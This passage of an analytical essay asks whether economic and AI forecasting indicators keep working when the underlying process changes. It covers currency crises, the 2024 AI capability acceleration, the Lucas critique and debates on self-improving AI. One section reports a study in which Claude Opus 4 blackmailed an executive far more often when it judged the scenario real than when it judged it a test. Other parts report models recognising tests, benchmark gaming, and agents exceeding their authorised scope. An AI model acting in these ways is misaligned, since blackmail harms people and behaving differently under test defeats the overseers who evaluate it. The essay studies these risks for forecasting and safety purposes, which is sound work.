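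There is also a theoretical reason to expect warning models to have trouble. Berg and Pattillo note that sharp, predictable falls in a currency are hard to explain if speculators look ahead. If everyone knew that a currency would collapse next month, they would sell it today. A trusted warning could therefore change the timing of the event it predicts. This is close to the Lucas critique, the argument that relationships in past data can fail when a new policy changes the behaviour that produced them.

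### Which countries suffered in 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 struck many countries at once, some much harder than others, so it allowed a different test: whether an indicator could identify the most vulnerable countries even if it failed to predict the date. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, looked for such indicators among more than sixty possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier, across 107 countries. They treated the severity of the crisis as something that could not be measured directly, and inferred it from changes during 2008 in each country's output, stock market, exchange rate and credit rating.

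Rose and Spiegel (2011), in their update *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, added causes that other researchers had found useful and tried several measures of severity and several groups of countries. Richer countries and those with looser credit regulation seemed to suffer more. Otherwise, they found "few clear reliable indicators" in the pre-crisis data.

Frankel and Saravelos (2012), in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, reached a more positive result. They tested the suspicion that indicators useful in one round of crises usually fail in the next. To limit hindsight, they took their candidate indicators from a review of more than eighty earlier papers rather than looking for variables that fit 2008. The review singled out the central bank's foreign reserves and past movements in the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for differences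 in prices). Reserves in 2007 were a consistent and statistically significant indicator of which countries the crisis hit. A recent rise in the real exchange rate predicted both devaluation and a broader measure of pressure on the currency.

The two results from the same crisis differ partly because researchers measured the damage over different periods. Frankel and Saravelos use late 2008 to early 2009, and say that this probably explains why their results are stronger than those of papers with annual data, including Rose and Spiegel's. For example, a country's currency might start 2008 at 100, rise to 120 by August, fall to 100 by December and reach 90 in March 2009. Measured over the calendar year, the currency did not change, but from August to March it lost a quarter of its value. If low reserves made that fall more likely, only the August-to-March measure can show it.

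How well an indicator predicts damage also depends on the type of damage. A central bank can sell foreign reserves to support its currency, so reserves should predict changes in the exchange rate better than changes in, say, the stock market. Combining all types of damage into one score obscures this link, because a country with a collapsing currency and steady output gets a middling result.

The choice of countries can have a similar effect. Suppose reserves protect 60 countries with weak currencies, and the crisis hits 18 of the 30 with low reserves and 6 of the 30 with high reserves, a ratio of three to one. If the sample also includes 40 countries where reserves make no difference, and the crisis hits 8 of the 20 in each reserve group, the totals become 26 of 50 and 14 of 50. The ratio falls below two to one, even though the indicator works as well as before in the original 60 countries.

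These choices don't settle the dispute, because Rose and Spiegel's update varied both the outcome measure and the sample and still found little. Frankel and Saravelos also chose their window after the crisis, when they already knew which months had been worst. Their evidence that an indicator transferred is still the best among these cases, because earlier studies had singled out reserves before 2008. But it concerns which countries would suffer, and a government in 2007 also needed to know when a crisis would come.

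### From economic crises to AI

In each economic crisis some indicators were informative and others weren't, which counts against treating transfer as all or nothing. A single value of t for AI indicators in general would hide large differences between them. The recessions of 1990 and 2001 suggest that an indicator's accuracy on past events is a poor guide to its value of t. The cause that each indicator detects is a better starting point. Interest rates were informative about recessions that followed tight monetary policy. Similarly, an indicator based on training compute may detect progress from larger training runs but miss an acceleration in which AI systems find better algorithms while computing power stays fixed.

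An average failure rate calculated from these cases could be too high, because economists write papers about surprising failures more readily than about routine successes. But the economists had advantages that AI forecasters lack. Researchers on currency crises could draw on dozens of earlier collapses, and Rose and Spiegel could compare 107 countries in the 2008 crisis. The few companies that build the most advanced AI systems use similar methods and could all reach self-sustaining acceleration at around the same time, which would leave forecasters little to compare.

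Only the causes of the economic crises were new. The downturn of 1990 was still a fall in output and employment, and the Asian crisis was still a collapse of currencies, so economists knew what their models were supposed to predict and could recognise a miss. An indicator of self-sustaining acceleration or loss of control has to handle both a new cause and a new kind of outcome. If the links between indicators and outcomes often fail when only the cause is new, there is little reason to expect them to be more dependable when both are.

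Recessions also recur, so Stock and Watson could study why their model missed the 1990 recession, look for better indicators and test them again in the 2001 recession. After a lasting loss of control over AI, people might have no chance to use what they learned from a missed warning.

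## The 2024 acceleration as a test of AI trend indicators

AI progress sped up in 2024, the same year developers changed how they improved their models. In September, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Human researchers made this change, so the jump was still paradigm-internal. But it is the closest parallel in AI's history to the recession of 1990, because we can check whether indicators that fitted progress under one method kept working under the next.

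### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

A single benchmark can't show whether progress sped up over several years, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. If C equals D, the model scores 50%.

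A score depends only on the difference between C and D, so it can't show by itself how capable a model is. A model with C = 2 scores 50% on a benchmark with D = 2, as does a model with C = 3 on a benchmark with D = 3. Their scores differ only if both models take the same test. With α = 2, the stronger model would score 88% on the easier benchmark. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models, each with results on at least four benchmarks, so that the overlaps would place all the models and benchmarks on one scale. They left release dates and training compute out of the fit, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

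Epoch AI, the research organisation where three of the five researchers work, uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. Its scale is different, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration among models that were the most capable when they came out. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, and estimated the breakpoint's date from the data. They counted an acceleration if the second line was more than twice as steep as the first.

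### The break in the data

On the real data, the breakpoint fell in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units per year before the breakpoint and 0.689 units per year after it, a ratio of 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2. Epoch AI later ran a similar search on the ECI and on METR's time horizons.

| Data | Estimated break | Later pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Joined benchmarks, models from 2023 on | April 2024 | 1.95 |
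| Joined benchmarks, earlier models included | Mid-2024 | 1.7 |
| ECI, December 2021 to December 2025 | April 2024 | 1.85 |
| Time horizons | October 2024 | 1.4 |

All four ratios are below 2, so under the rule Ho and colleagues set, the detector missed the one acceleration in the record. With a threshold of 1.5, three of the four would have counted as detections. But anyone who lowers the threshold now already knows that the acceleration happened, and a lower threshold also produces more false alarms.

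The near miss is well within the margin of error. Epoch AI's ECI analysis uses only 17 leading models, and its 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1. That is good evidence of some acceleration, but it could be anything from a modest one to a tripling. The analysis also compared the two-line fit only with a single straight line, not with a curve that steepens gradually.

Ho and colleagues also tested a forecast that took a straight line through the leading models up to the start of September 2024 and extended it by a year. The forecast was slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen the worst date for such a forecast, and by that standard a small error is a decent result. However, by their own estimate the trend had broken five months earlier, and the straight-line forecast still didn't fully reflect the change. Someone in September 2024 also couldn't have computed the same capability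 scores, because 17 of the benchmarks Ho and colleagues list came out later.

Over a longer period, the old slope would have led to a much larger error. The ECI rose by about 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it. A forecast that kept the old slope from April 2024 would have been about 12 points too low by December 2025, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

### Whether reasoning models caused it

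The estimated break comes about five months before the first reasoning models were released on 12 September 2024, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for the break's date ends on 19 August. These dates don't rule out reasoning models as the cause, because the fitting method could produce the same result even if they were responsible.

The two lines have to meet, so the method can't represent a sudden jump. If capability jumps in September and then climbs faster, the best-fitting second line will start before the jump. Epoch AI's newer ECI data, which run to 1 September 2026 and have separate trends for reasoning models and other models, can be used to estimate the size of this effect. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning trend stood at 137.3 and rose by about 14.2 points a year, while the other trend stood at 132.6 and rose by about 6.4. Extended backwards, the lines close the 4.7-point gap at 7.8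 points a year, so they meet about seven months earlier, in February 2024. A jump in September can therefore look like a change in slope in the spring. The interval for the date doesn't remove this problem, because Epoch AI calculated it by refitting the same kind of joined lines.

Other evidence does count against the idea that reasoning models explain the whole acceleration. In the same ECI data, the best score among models without reasoning rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. It then rose by 10 points in less than 11 months, to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Some of that gain came before September 2024, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. Time horizons also provide some evidence against the idea. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, had a time horizon of about 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes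 for o1-preview, although the margins of error overlap widely.

Part of the contrast also comes from an unusually slow year before the break. GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The year before, the step up from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had been about 7 points. A record that begins with GPT-4 therefore starts on a flat stretch, which makes the later climb look more like a break. This fits the lower ratio of 1.7 that Ho and colleagues found when they included earlier models.

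Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve by how well they forecast data held back from the fitting. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning and other models forecast best, with a jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That test allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained models for much. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real break.

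Reasoning models probably explain much of the faster pace after September 2024, but not the gains of the preceding spring. Epoch AI warns that several changes came within a few months, including more reinforcement learning (training in which a model gets rewards for good results) and more computing power for each answer. The acceleration was clearest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. An indicator based on those subjects may be a poor guide to the ability to choose research questions, which is harder to score.

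Forecasts from several curves that keep getting steeper are nearly as accurate as those from the separate lines. This makes self-sustaining acceleration hard to identify early, because a single step up to a faster, constant pace can look like a continually rising pace for a year or two. The newer ECI data fit a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, which favours the single step.

### What an alarm is worth

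One historical break can't show how often a detector is right, so Ho and colleagues also tested theirs on simulated data. They generated artificial models and benchmarks, made capability speed up on a known date, and measured how long the method took to detect the change. With a moderate amount of noise, it detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. It detected larger accelerations hardly any sooner. Noise had a much larger effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

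Ho and colleagues then simulated histories with no acceleration. The method falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the monitoring period. They describe the method as a tool for flagging cases that deserve a closer look, and recommend combining it with other evidence.

Even if the detector never missed a real doubling, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance that the pace had doubled should raise that to 12% after an alarm. The maximum ratio is 7.1 at the lowest false-alarm rate, which would raise the 5% to 27%, and 1.9 at the highest, which would raise it to 9%. These figures apply only to the kind of change in pace that was simulated. For self-sustaining acceleration, the doubt about transfer makes an alarm weaker evidence. With t = 0.3, the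 average likelihood ratio falls from 2.6 to about 1.5.

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) reports better simulated results for another detector, designed to identify progress whose acceleration is itself increasing. It caught between 85% and 95% of such cases, with false-alarm rates of 5% to 15%, so an alarm would have a likelihood ratio between about 6 and 19. Orban acknowledges that the method still needs suitable real data. The two detectors' figures come from different simulations and use different definitions of an acceleration, so they can't be used to determine which detector would do better on AI's actual record.

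That record is too short to show whether a detector is reliable. It has perhaps two stretches with no break in the trend that could test for false alarms, one before spring 2024 and one since September 2024. If a detector had a 38% chance of a false alarm in each stretch, and the stretches were independent, it would still have a 38% chance (0.62 × 0.62) of raising no false alarms in either.

### Benchmarks that change with the models

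The simulations also assume that benchmarks keep getting harder at the same rate when AI progress speeds up. In practice, people write harder tests when models master the existing ones. The 17 benchmarks mentioned above appeared in less than eight months, between the end of October 2024 and June 2025. Some of that clustering reflects Epoch AI's preference for tests that models haven't yet mastered, but new tests clearly don't appear on a fixed schedule.

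Faster growth in benchmark difficulty could make the detector more or less reliable. If designers keep pace with the models, more scores fall in the middle of the range, where they are most informative. But new benchmarks are the hardest to place on the scale, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones because so few models have done well on them. If a benchmark's estimated difficulty is 0.2 units too high, a model whose only score is 50% on that benchmark will appear 0.2 units too capable. That equals more than four months of progress at the average pace of 0.55 units a year, so such an error in the latest data could look like an acceleration. A simulation in which difficulty sped up along with capability would show which effect is larger.

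### METR's time horizons and their ceiling

METR's measure avoids some of this trouble because an hour of skilled human work is the same unit whichever models exist. According to Ho and colleagues, METR's original analysis suggested that the horizon's doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four during 2024, a 1.75-fold speed-up. Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up, 1.4-fold, using its own method and more recent data.

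In January 2026, METR (2026) published a new version of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Some of the decrease from the earlier estimate comes from the change of version, whose effect Costa measured, so progress did not necessarily speed up again between the two analyses.

METR made the new version mainly to keep up with improving models. Measuring a horizon well requires enough tasks that the best models fail, and METR had few of those. In the older data, o1-preview's horizon was 22 minutes, with a margin of error from 12 to 41 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the estimate was 4.8 hours, with a margin from 1.8 to 20 hours. METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but in its progress report for February 2026 it still described the larger set as nearly saturated.

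That spring, less than two years after the time horizon had tracked AI progress through a change of method, models exceeded what METR's tasks could reliably measure. METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. If the pace of progress doubled now, the reading would be "more than 16 hours" both before and after. The time horizon is now the always-silent indicator from the earlier calculation, so the absence of an alarm is very little evidence that progress hasn't sped up.

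The ECI has no such fixed ceiling, because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks. It still gives usable scores in late 2026, but only by relying on the newest benchmarks, whose difficulty is the least certain.

### Detecting a break and warning of one

A break can be detected only after the pace of progress has changed, so detecting one doesn't provide advance warning. None of these analyses produced a signal before April 2024, and none was designed to. They tested for a bend in capability scores, which is visible only once some models have been released after it.

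Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves comes closest to testing whether trends could have given warning of the acceleration, because it repeatedly forecast later models from earlier ones. But the best-performing method has to fit a line for reasoning models, which requires results from at least two dates. There were no reasoning models before September 2024, and the second date came in December, when o1 took the lead on the ECI. A forecaster would have needed evidence about the cause to give a warning in early 2024, such as how much computing power companies were moving into reinforcement learning, and companies rarely publish that.

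The record is therefore weak evidence that the indicators can detect an acceleration, and it contains no example of a warning before one. Detection also took longer in practice than in the simulations. METR pointed to a possible acceleration in March 2025, eleven months after the break on the ECI and about five months after the break Epoch AI found in the time horizons. Ho and colleagues published their analysis in December 2025. The delays were partly due to the time it took to invent the methods, so a team that runs them every month could be faster next time.

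Late detection can still be useful if the new pace lasts. In December 2025 the leading model on the ECI, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 155.1. From data up to that month, Epoch AI had estimated a slope of 15.5 points a year. Extending the score at that rate gives 162.7 for 9 June 2026, and Claude Fable 5, which took the lead that day, scored 162.5. The slope from before the break would have given 159.2. Anyone who had accepted that a break had occurred could have forecast the leading score well six months ahead, and such a forecast gives warning of a danger that arises only at some higher level of capability.

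The delay in detection matters much more when acceleration is self-sustaining. Ho and colleagues' simulations included an eightfold increase in pace, which the method also took months to detect. At that speed, AI would progress as much in three months as in two years at the old pace. If the pace kept rising in the meantime, the slope measured at detection would already understate the current pace.

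Public trends lag further because they include a model only after its release. The website Globaia reports that METR assessed AI research at Anthropic in a document dated 5 November 2026 and estimated that the company's pace of progress had about doubled. METR drew partly on results from unreleased models, and cautioned that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The ECI data up to September 2026 show no second break. Both can be correct, because one company can speed up before it releases the models that would change the overall trend.

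## When researchers, developers and AI systems change their behaviour

Extending the ECI's new trend by six months from December 2025 predicted the leading score almost exactly. The forecast worked because researchers and companies kept doing much the same things. If AI systems took over the research, or if companies stopped training because a score alarmed them, forecasters couldn't use the old trend to predict what would happen next. Economists have argued about this problem since the 1970s, and people now raise it in debates about AI.

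### Lucas and the Phillips curve

When prices rise quickly, unemployment tends to be low. Economists call this relation the Phillips curve, and the large forecasting models of the 1960s and 1970s contained versions of it. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these models, however well they forecast, couldn't support the conclusion that governments could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

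Lucas imagines many sellers, each of whom sees the price of their own product but not the general price level. When a seller's price goes up, demand for that product may have grown, which is a reason to produce more. Or all prices may be rising, which isn't. Sellers therefore produce more than usual only when prices rise faster than they expected. In simplified form,

output = normal output + b × (inflation − expected inflation)

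Suppose b is 0.5 and sellers expect inflation of 2%, its usual average. Output is then 1% above normal in a year with 4% inflation and 1% below normal in a year with none. An economist who studies these years will find a stable relation, in which each extra point of inflation goes with an extra half point of output. If the government raises average inflation to 6%, the old relation predicts that output will stay 2% above normal permanently. But once sellers expect 6%, output returns to normal. The relation in the data was real, but it depended on what sellers expected, and the policy changed their expectations.

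The slope b can also change. In Lucas's model, it is proportional to τ²/(σ² + τ²), where σ² is the variance of the general price level and τ² is the variance of individual prices around that level. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. If a new policy then triples σ², the fraction falls to one quarter and b halves, because sellers can infer less from a price rise about demand for their own product.

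The Lucas critique, discussed earlier with currency crises, is the general form of this argument. People make the best decisions they can for the conditions they expect, and a new policy changes those conditions, so forecasts based on past behaviour can be far off. For example, economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit by assuming that firms thought it permanent. Lucas calculated that a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as those estimates implied, because firms would hurry to use it.

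Lucas wrote that for short-term forecasts his conclusion is "of only occasional significance", partly because forecasters keep adjusting their equations to recent data. The six-month ECI forecast is a short-term success of this kind. He objected to treating such successes as evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. He also thought that economists could hope to predict how people would react to a rule they know and understand, but not to a series of unexplained decisions.

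### Moore's law when computers do the engineering

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the critique to machines that improve themselves. A chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil had extended Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to a time when a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky had once asked Kurzweil why the trend should keep its old pace after such powerful minds existed. Kurzweil answered, on the spot, that those minds were what would keep it going.

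Yudkowsky thinks this gets cause and effect backwards. He argues that chips improved every 18 months because human engineers, who think at a fixed speed, needed about that long to solve the next set of problems. Moore's law describes the pace of their work, so faster engineers should beat it. His extreme case is an engineer who thinks a million times as fast as a person and does a year of thinking in 31 seconds. If the next generation of chips still took 18 months, this engineer would have 1.5 million years to think about it.

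Yudkowsky then offers a calculation that he calls just as naive as extending the old line. Suppose that the engineers run on the computers they design, and that each doubling of speed takes them 18 months of their own time. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and so on:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 18 / (1 − ½) = 36 months

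After 36 months, computers would be infinitely fast.

The same idea can be written as an equation. Let t be calendar time and y the time that the engineers experience. Moore's law makes computer speed grow exponentially with y, so in suitable units the speed is e^y. Because the engineers run on these computers, the speed is also the rate at which their own time passes:

dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −log(c − t), where c depends on the starting point. Computer speed is then 1/(c − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches c. With a doubling time of 18 months, c is 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. This is shorter than the sum's 36 months because the engineers now benefit from each small gain immediately, instead of waiting for a full doubling.

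Yudkowsky doesn't believe either figure. He expects physical limits to stop the process, and accepts that it might not follow such a curve even before then. Fast thinkers may also have to wait for slow tools and experiments. He predicts only that progress would be much faster than under the old Moore's law. He concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and that proposing curves nobody can observe directly leaves plenty of room for error.

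The sum also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each one instead takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, the intervals shrink more slowly, from 18 months to 12.7 and then 9, and add up to 61 months. If each one takes twice as much work as the last, the faster engineers still need 18 months every time, and Moore's law continues at the same pace as before.

Yudkowsky thinks history counts against such a steep rise in difficulty. He notes that Intel had to invest exponentially more researcher-hours, but that computing power doubled faster than this investment did. If researcher-hours were the only input, each doubling must have taken less than twice as much work as the one before. However, engineers also used computers to design chips, and by 2013 some chips had more than two billion transistors, too many to design without computers. If we count the computers' contribution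 as work, the difficulty may have risen more steeply than we would estimate from researcher-hours alone.

### Hanson's answer

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, distrusted the new quantities in this argument. Anyone can count the transistors on a chip, but nobody has measured how difficult the next chip is or how fast engineers' knowledge grows. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, a blog post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson writes that it is "way too easy" to invent new theories and abstractions. He argues that people should first try them on nearby cases that they know well, and apply only the successful ones to distant cases. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), he explained that the abstractions he relied on most came from research on economic growth. In a later essay, *Vet Abstractions*, he calls untested abstractions his main criticism of discussions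 of AI risk.

Psychological research gives some support to forecasting from past cases. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they plan the details. Yudkowsky accepts this finding but points out that one year's Christmas shopping is much like another's. Research by machines may differ from all past research more than the past cases differ from one another.

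Yudkowsky shows that Moore's law can't by itself justify a forecast for a world in which computers do the engineering. He also gives a good reason to expect faster progress there if slow thinking was the main thing holding engineers back, but he can't say how much faster. The figures of 26, 36 and 61 months all come from the same idea with slightly different assumptions, and changing one more assumption removes the acceleration altogether. Hanson is right that anyone who can choose an unmeasured difficulty curve can get almost any result. But his point doesn't justify extending the old trend, because that assumes progress would continue at the same pace after computers replaced the engineers, which nobody has tested on a nearby case either.

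Some of Yudkowsky's ideas can meet Hanson's demand. He suggests modelling chess programs' progress as a function of computing power and the time engineers spend on the software. By his figures, the program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above IBM's Deep Blue while using about a fifth of the computing power. A model based only on hardware would have missed this gain, so including the programmers' work was useful even before any program could do that work itself. Economists now estimate similar models for AI research.

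### When AI systems replace the researchers

An AI indicator can stop predicting events because AI systems replace the researchers whose output set the trend, because developers and governments act on the indicator, or because a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Only the reaction of developers and governments is close to the case Lucas described, in which the same people change their decisions.

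Replacing researchers with AI systems changes how the work gets done, so it would alter the trend even if nobody had looked at the indicator or changed a policy. Lucas says in a footnote that not all changes in economic equations come from people's expectations, and gives technological change as an example of another cause. Yudkowsky takes from Lucas the advice to look for causes beneath a trend, but the mechanism is different.

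If people's reactions to the indicator broke the link, a developer might preserve the link by keeping the indicator secret. But secrecy would not help if the link depended on human researchers and AI systems had taken over their work. To allow for that, an indicator would have to track who does the research as well as what they achieve. If Yudkowsky is right about the direction, a trend estimated from human research would be too slow, and an alarm based on it would come too late.

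### When developers and governments act on the indicator

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI also paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and, by its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. These decisions responded partly to a judgement about capability and partly to the July attack on Hugging Face, so they weren't purely a reaction to an indicator. But they show that a developer may change the pace of its progress after a warning.

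A pause this short would barely show in the trend. The ECI for reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year, so even a two-week halt to all progress would leave the score only about half a point below the trend. A six-month halt would leave it about 7 points below, roughly the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The scores would be flat because the developer thought its systems were already dangerous, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that AI research had run into difficulties and that dangerous systems were further away.

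Developers can also change what the public can measure. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The ECI includes only released models, so this decision keeps the model's score out of the index without making the model less capable. In *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), the Associated Press reported a wider pause that month. OpenAI said the pause covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models, so a warning can also interrupt the tests that would supply the next measurement.

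Less dramatic reactions can distort an indicator too. Once a benchmark matters, companies have reason to raise the score directly. Sarma and colleagues report that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to LM Arena, a public chatbot ranking, was specially tuned and differed considerably from the one it released. They also cite a finding that GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that its training data may have included the test. In both cases the score could rise without a matching rise in ability.

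All these reactions also affect later backtests, because the record contains only what happened after people had responded. In an invented record of 100 periods, an event is on its way in 10. The indicator sounds an alarm in 8 of those 10 and in 18 of the other 90, so its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 20%. The table shows how the same alarms would look to a later researcher if people had acted on them.

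| Response to an alarm | Events after an alarm | Events without an alarm | Apparent hit rate | Apparent false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 80% | 20% |
| Prevents half of the coming events | 4 | 2 | 67% | 23% |
| Prevents all of the coming events | 0 | 2 | 0% | 27% |
| Causes an event after half of the false alarms | 17 | 2 | 89% | 11% |

If people used an indicator to prevent every event it warned of, the record would contain only the events it missed, and the indicator would look worthless. If precautions against a loss of control always succeeded, the record would also never include a completed case.

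The last row shows the opposite problem, in which an alarm helps to bring about the event. A company warned that rivals are close to automating research, for example, might speed up its own attempt. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can fulfil themselves in this way. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it by discouraging investment. Their example is Moore's law, which the semiconductor industry used as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace.

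Yudkowsky mentions in a note that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to match the industry's expectations. If so, Moore's law held steady partly because companies aimed for it, which makes the trend weaker evidence for both sides of the argument about how hard it was to make better chips. Its success in backtests also might not carry over to companies with much faster engineers, because they could choose a different target.

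### When a model recognises a test

Safety tests are useful only if a model behaves in much the same way outside them. In *Agentic Misalignment*, an Anthropic study, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real or a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test.

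Every run was a test, so neither figure measures how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model had written rather than assigning its belief, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, the gap between the figures is large enough to matter to anyone tracking such rates over time.

Suppose these two rates stay fixed and successive models change only by becoming better at recognising tests. If a model recognises half of its tests, the overall blackmail rate is 30.8%. If a later model recognises nine tests in ten, the rate drops to 11.4%. The later model would look much safer, although it would behave exactly the same in situations it takes to be real. An indicator based on this rate would show less risk as models became more capable, and a backtest on older models that seldom recognised tests wouldn't reveal the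 problem.

Lucas's sellers are somewhat similar, since they also acted on what they believed about their situation, but they were responding to a policy that affected their income. A model can respond differently to a test without expecting to gain or lose anything, for instance because its training rewarded different behaviour on text that looks like a test. Lucas recommended that governments announce clear rules in advance, but doing so here would not help and could make the tests easier to recognise.

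### Doubts among economists

In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) examined the evidence in every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper, and found "virtually no evidence" that supported the critique. They also tested the critique on an equation for the demand for money in the United Kingdom. The equation's coefficients stayed constant when the behaviour of its explanatory variables changed, contrary to what the critique would suggest, and they report that many other studies had found the same.

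One exception is Alogoskoufis and Smith's *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, which used British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987. It found sizeable shifts in wage equations when the behaviour of inflation changed, first when countries left the gold standard in 1914 and again when the fixed exchange rate system broke down from the late 1960s. Many other things changed over periods this long, but the timing is what one would expect from Lucas's argument.

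Some relations may change much sooner than others. In October 1979, the American central bank changed its policy to bring down inflation. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, but a substantial effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. One likely reason is that bond traders can react within minutes, while many wages stay fixed until the next contract. AI companies can also react quickly, as the pauses of 2026 showed, so an indicator they watch closely may lose its old meaning sooner than one they ignore.

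Hendry (2000) argues in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* that economic forecasts fail mainly because of the location shifts described earlier, in which the average level of a variable changes, rather than because of changes in how people react.

Hendry also doubts that people react as Lucas supposed. In an economy with sudden shifts, nobody can work out the true process behind prices or incomes, so sensible people may use crude rules, such as expecting the next change to equal the last one. They can keep using such a rule when policy changes, even though its forecasts will change, and the equations that describe their behaviour may then still hold.

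Hendry's explanation and Lucas's partly overlap. In the example with the sellers, a rise in expected inflation from 2% to 6% lowers output by 2% at any given rate of actual inflation. An economist who doesn't observe expectations would see an unexplained drop in the level of output, the kind of change Hendry blames for failed forecasts. He accepts that changed reactions can cause failures in this indirect way. A long training pause would likewise appear in the ECI as a drop below the old trend line.

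Hendry's work also suggests why researchers so rarely find evidence of the critique in data. He simulated a small economy with two variables over 120 periods. Halfway through, three of the four coefficients that linked the variables to their past values changed sign, while the averages stayed the same. A standard test at the 5% level detected the change less than 25% of the time, even when its timing was known. A policymaker who relied on a model of the whole period would sometimes have got the direction of a policy's effect wrong. The lack of evidence reported by Ericsson and Irons is therefore weaker support for stable behaviour than it seems.

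AI forecasters have much less data than Hendry's simulated economist. Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024 acceleration used 17 leading models. A model's tendency to behave better in tests also might not affect its capability score, so a smooth ECI trend is poor evidence that the link between capability and danger has stayed the same. Researchers can look for such a change more directly by giving a model the same task with and without signs that it is being tested and comparing what it does.

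## What past successes still say about priors

Some indicators stay reliable after people change how they do the underlying work. If an AI indicator has stayed reliable through several such changes, it seems reasonable to place some trust in it for the next one. This reply to the sceptic uses past changes to estimate t, the probability that an indicator's link transfers, and past transitions to estimate the prior, so it doesn't require a completed case of self-sustaining acceleration or loss of control.

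### Counting the changes that an indicator survived

Suppose an indicator has faced m changes of method and its link with capability survived s of them. A rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates its chance of surviving the next one as

t = (s + 1) / (m + 2)

The rule first treats every survival rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After three survivals in three changes, each rate p is weighted in proportion to p³, so the average rate is (1/5)/(1/4), or 0.8. The table applies estimates like this to the running example, which has a hit rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and a prior of 5%.

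| Changes survived | Estimate of t | Probability after an alarm | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.80 | 15.2% | 2.1% |
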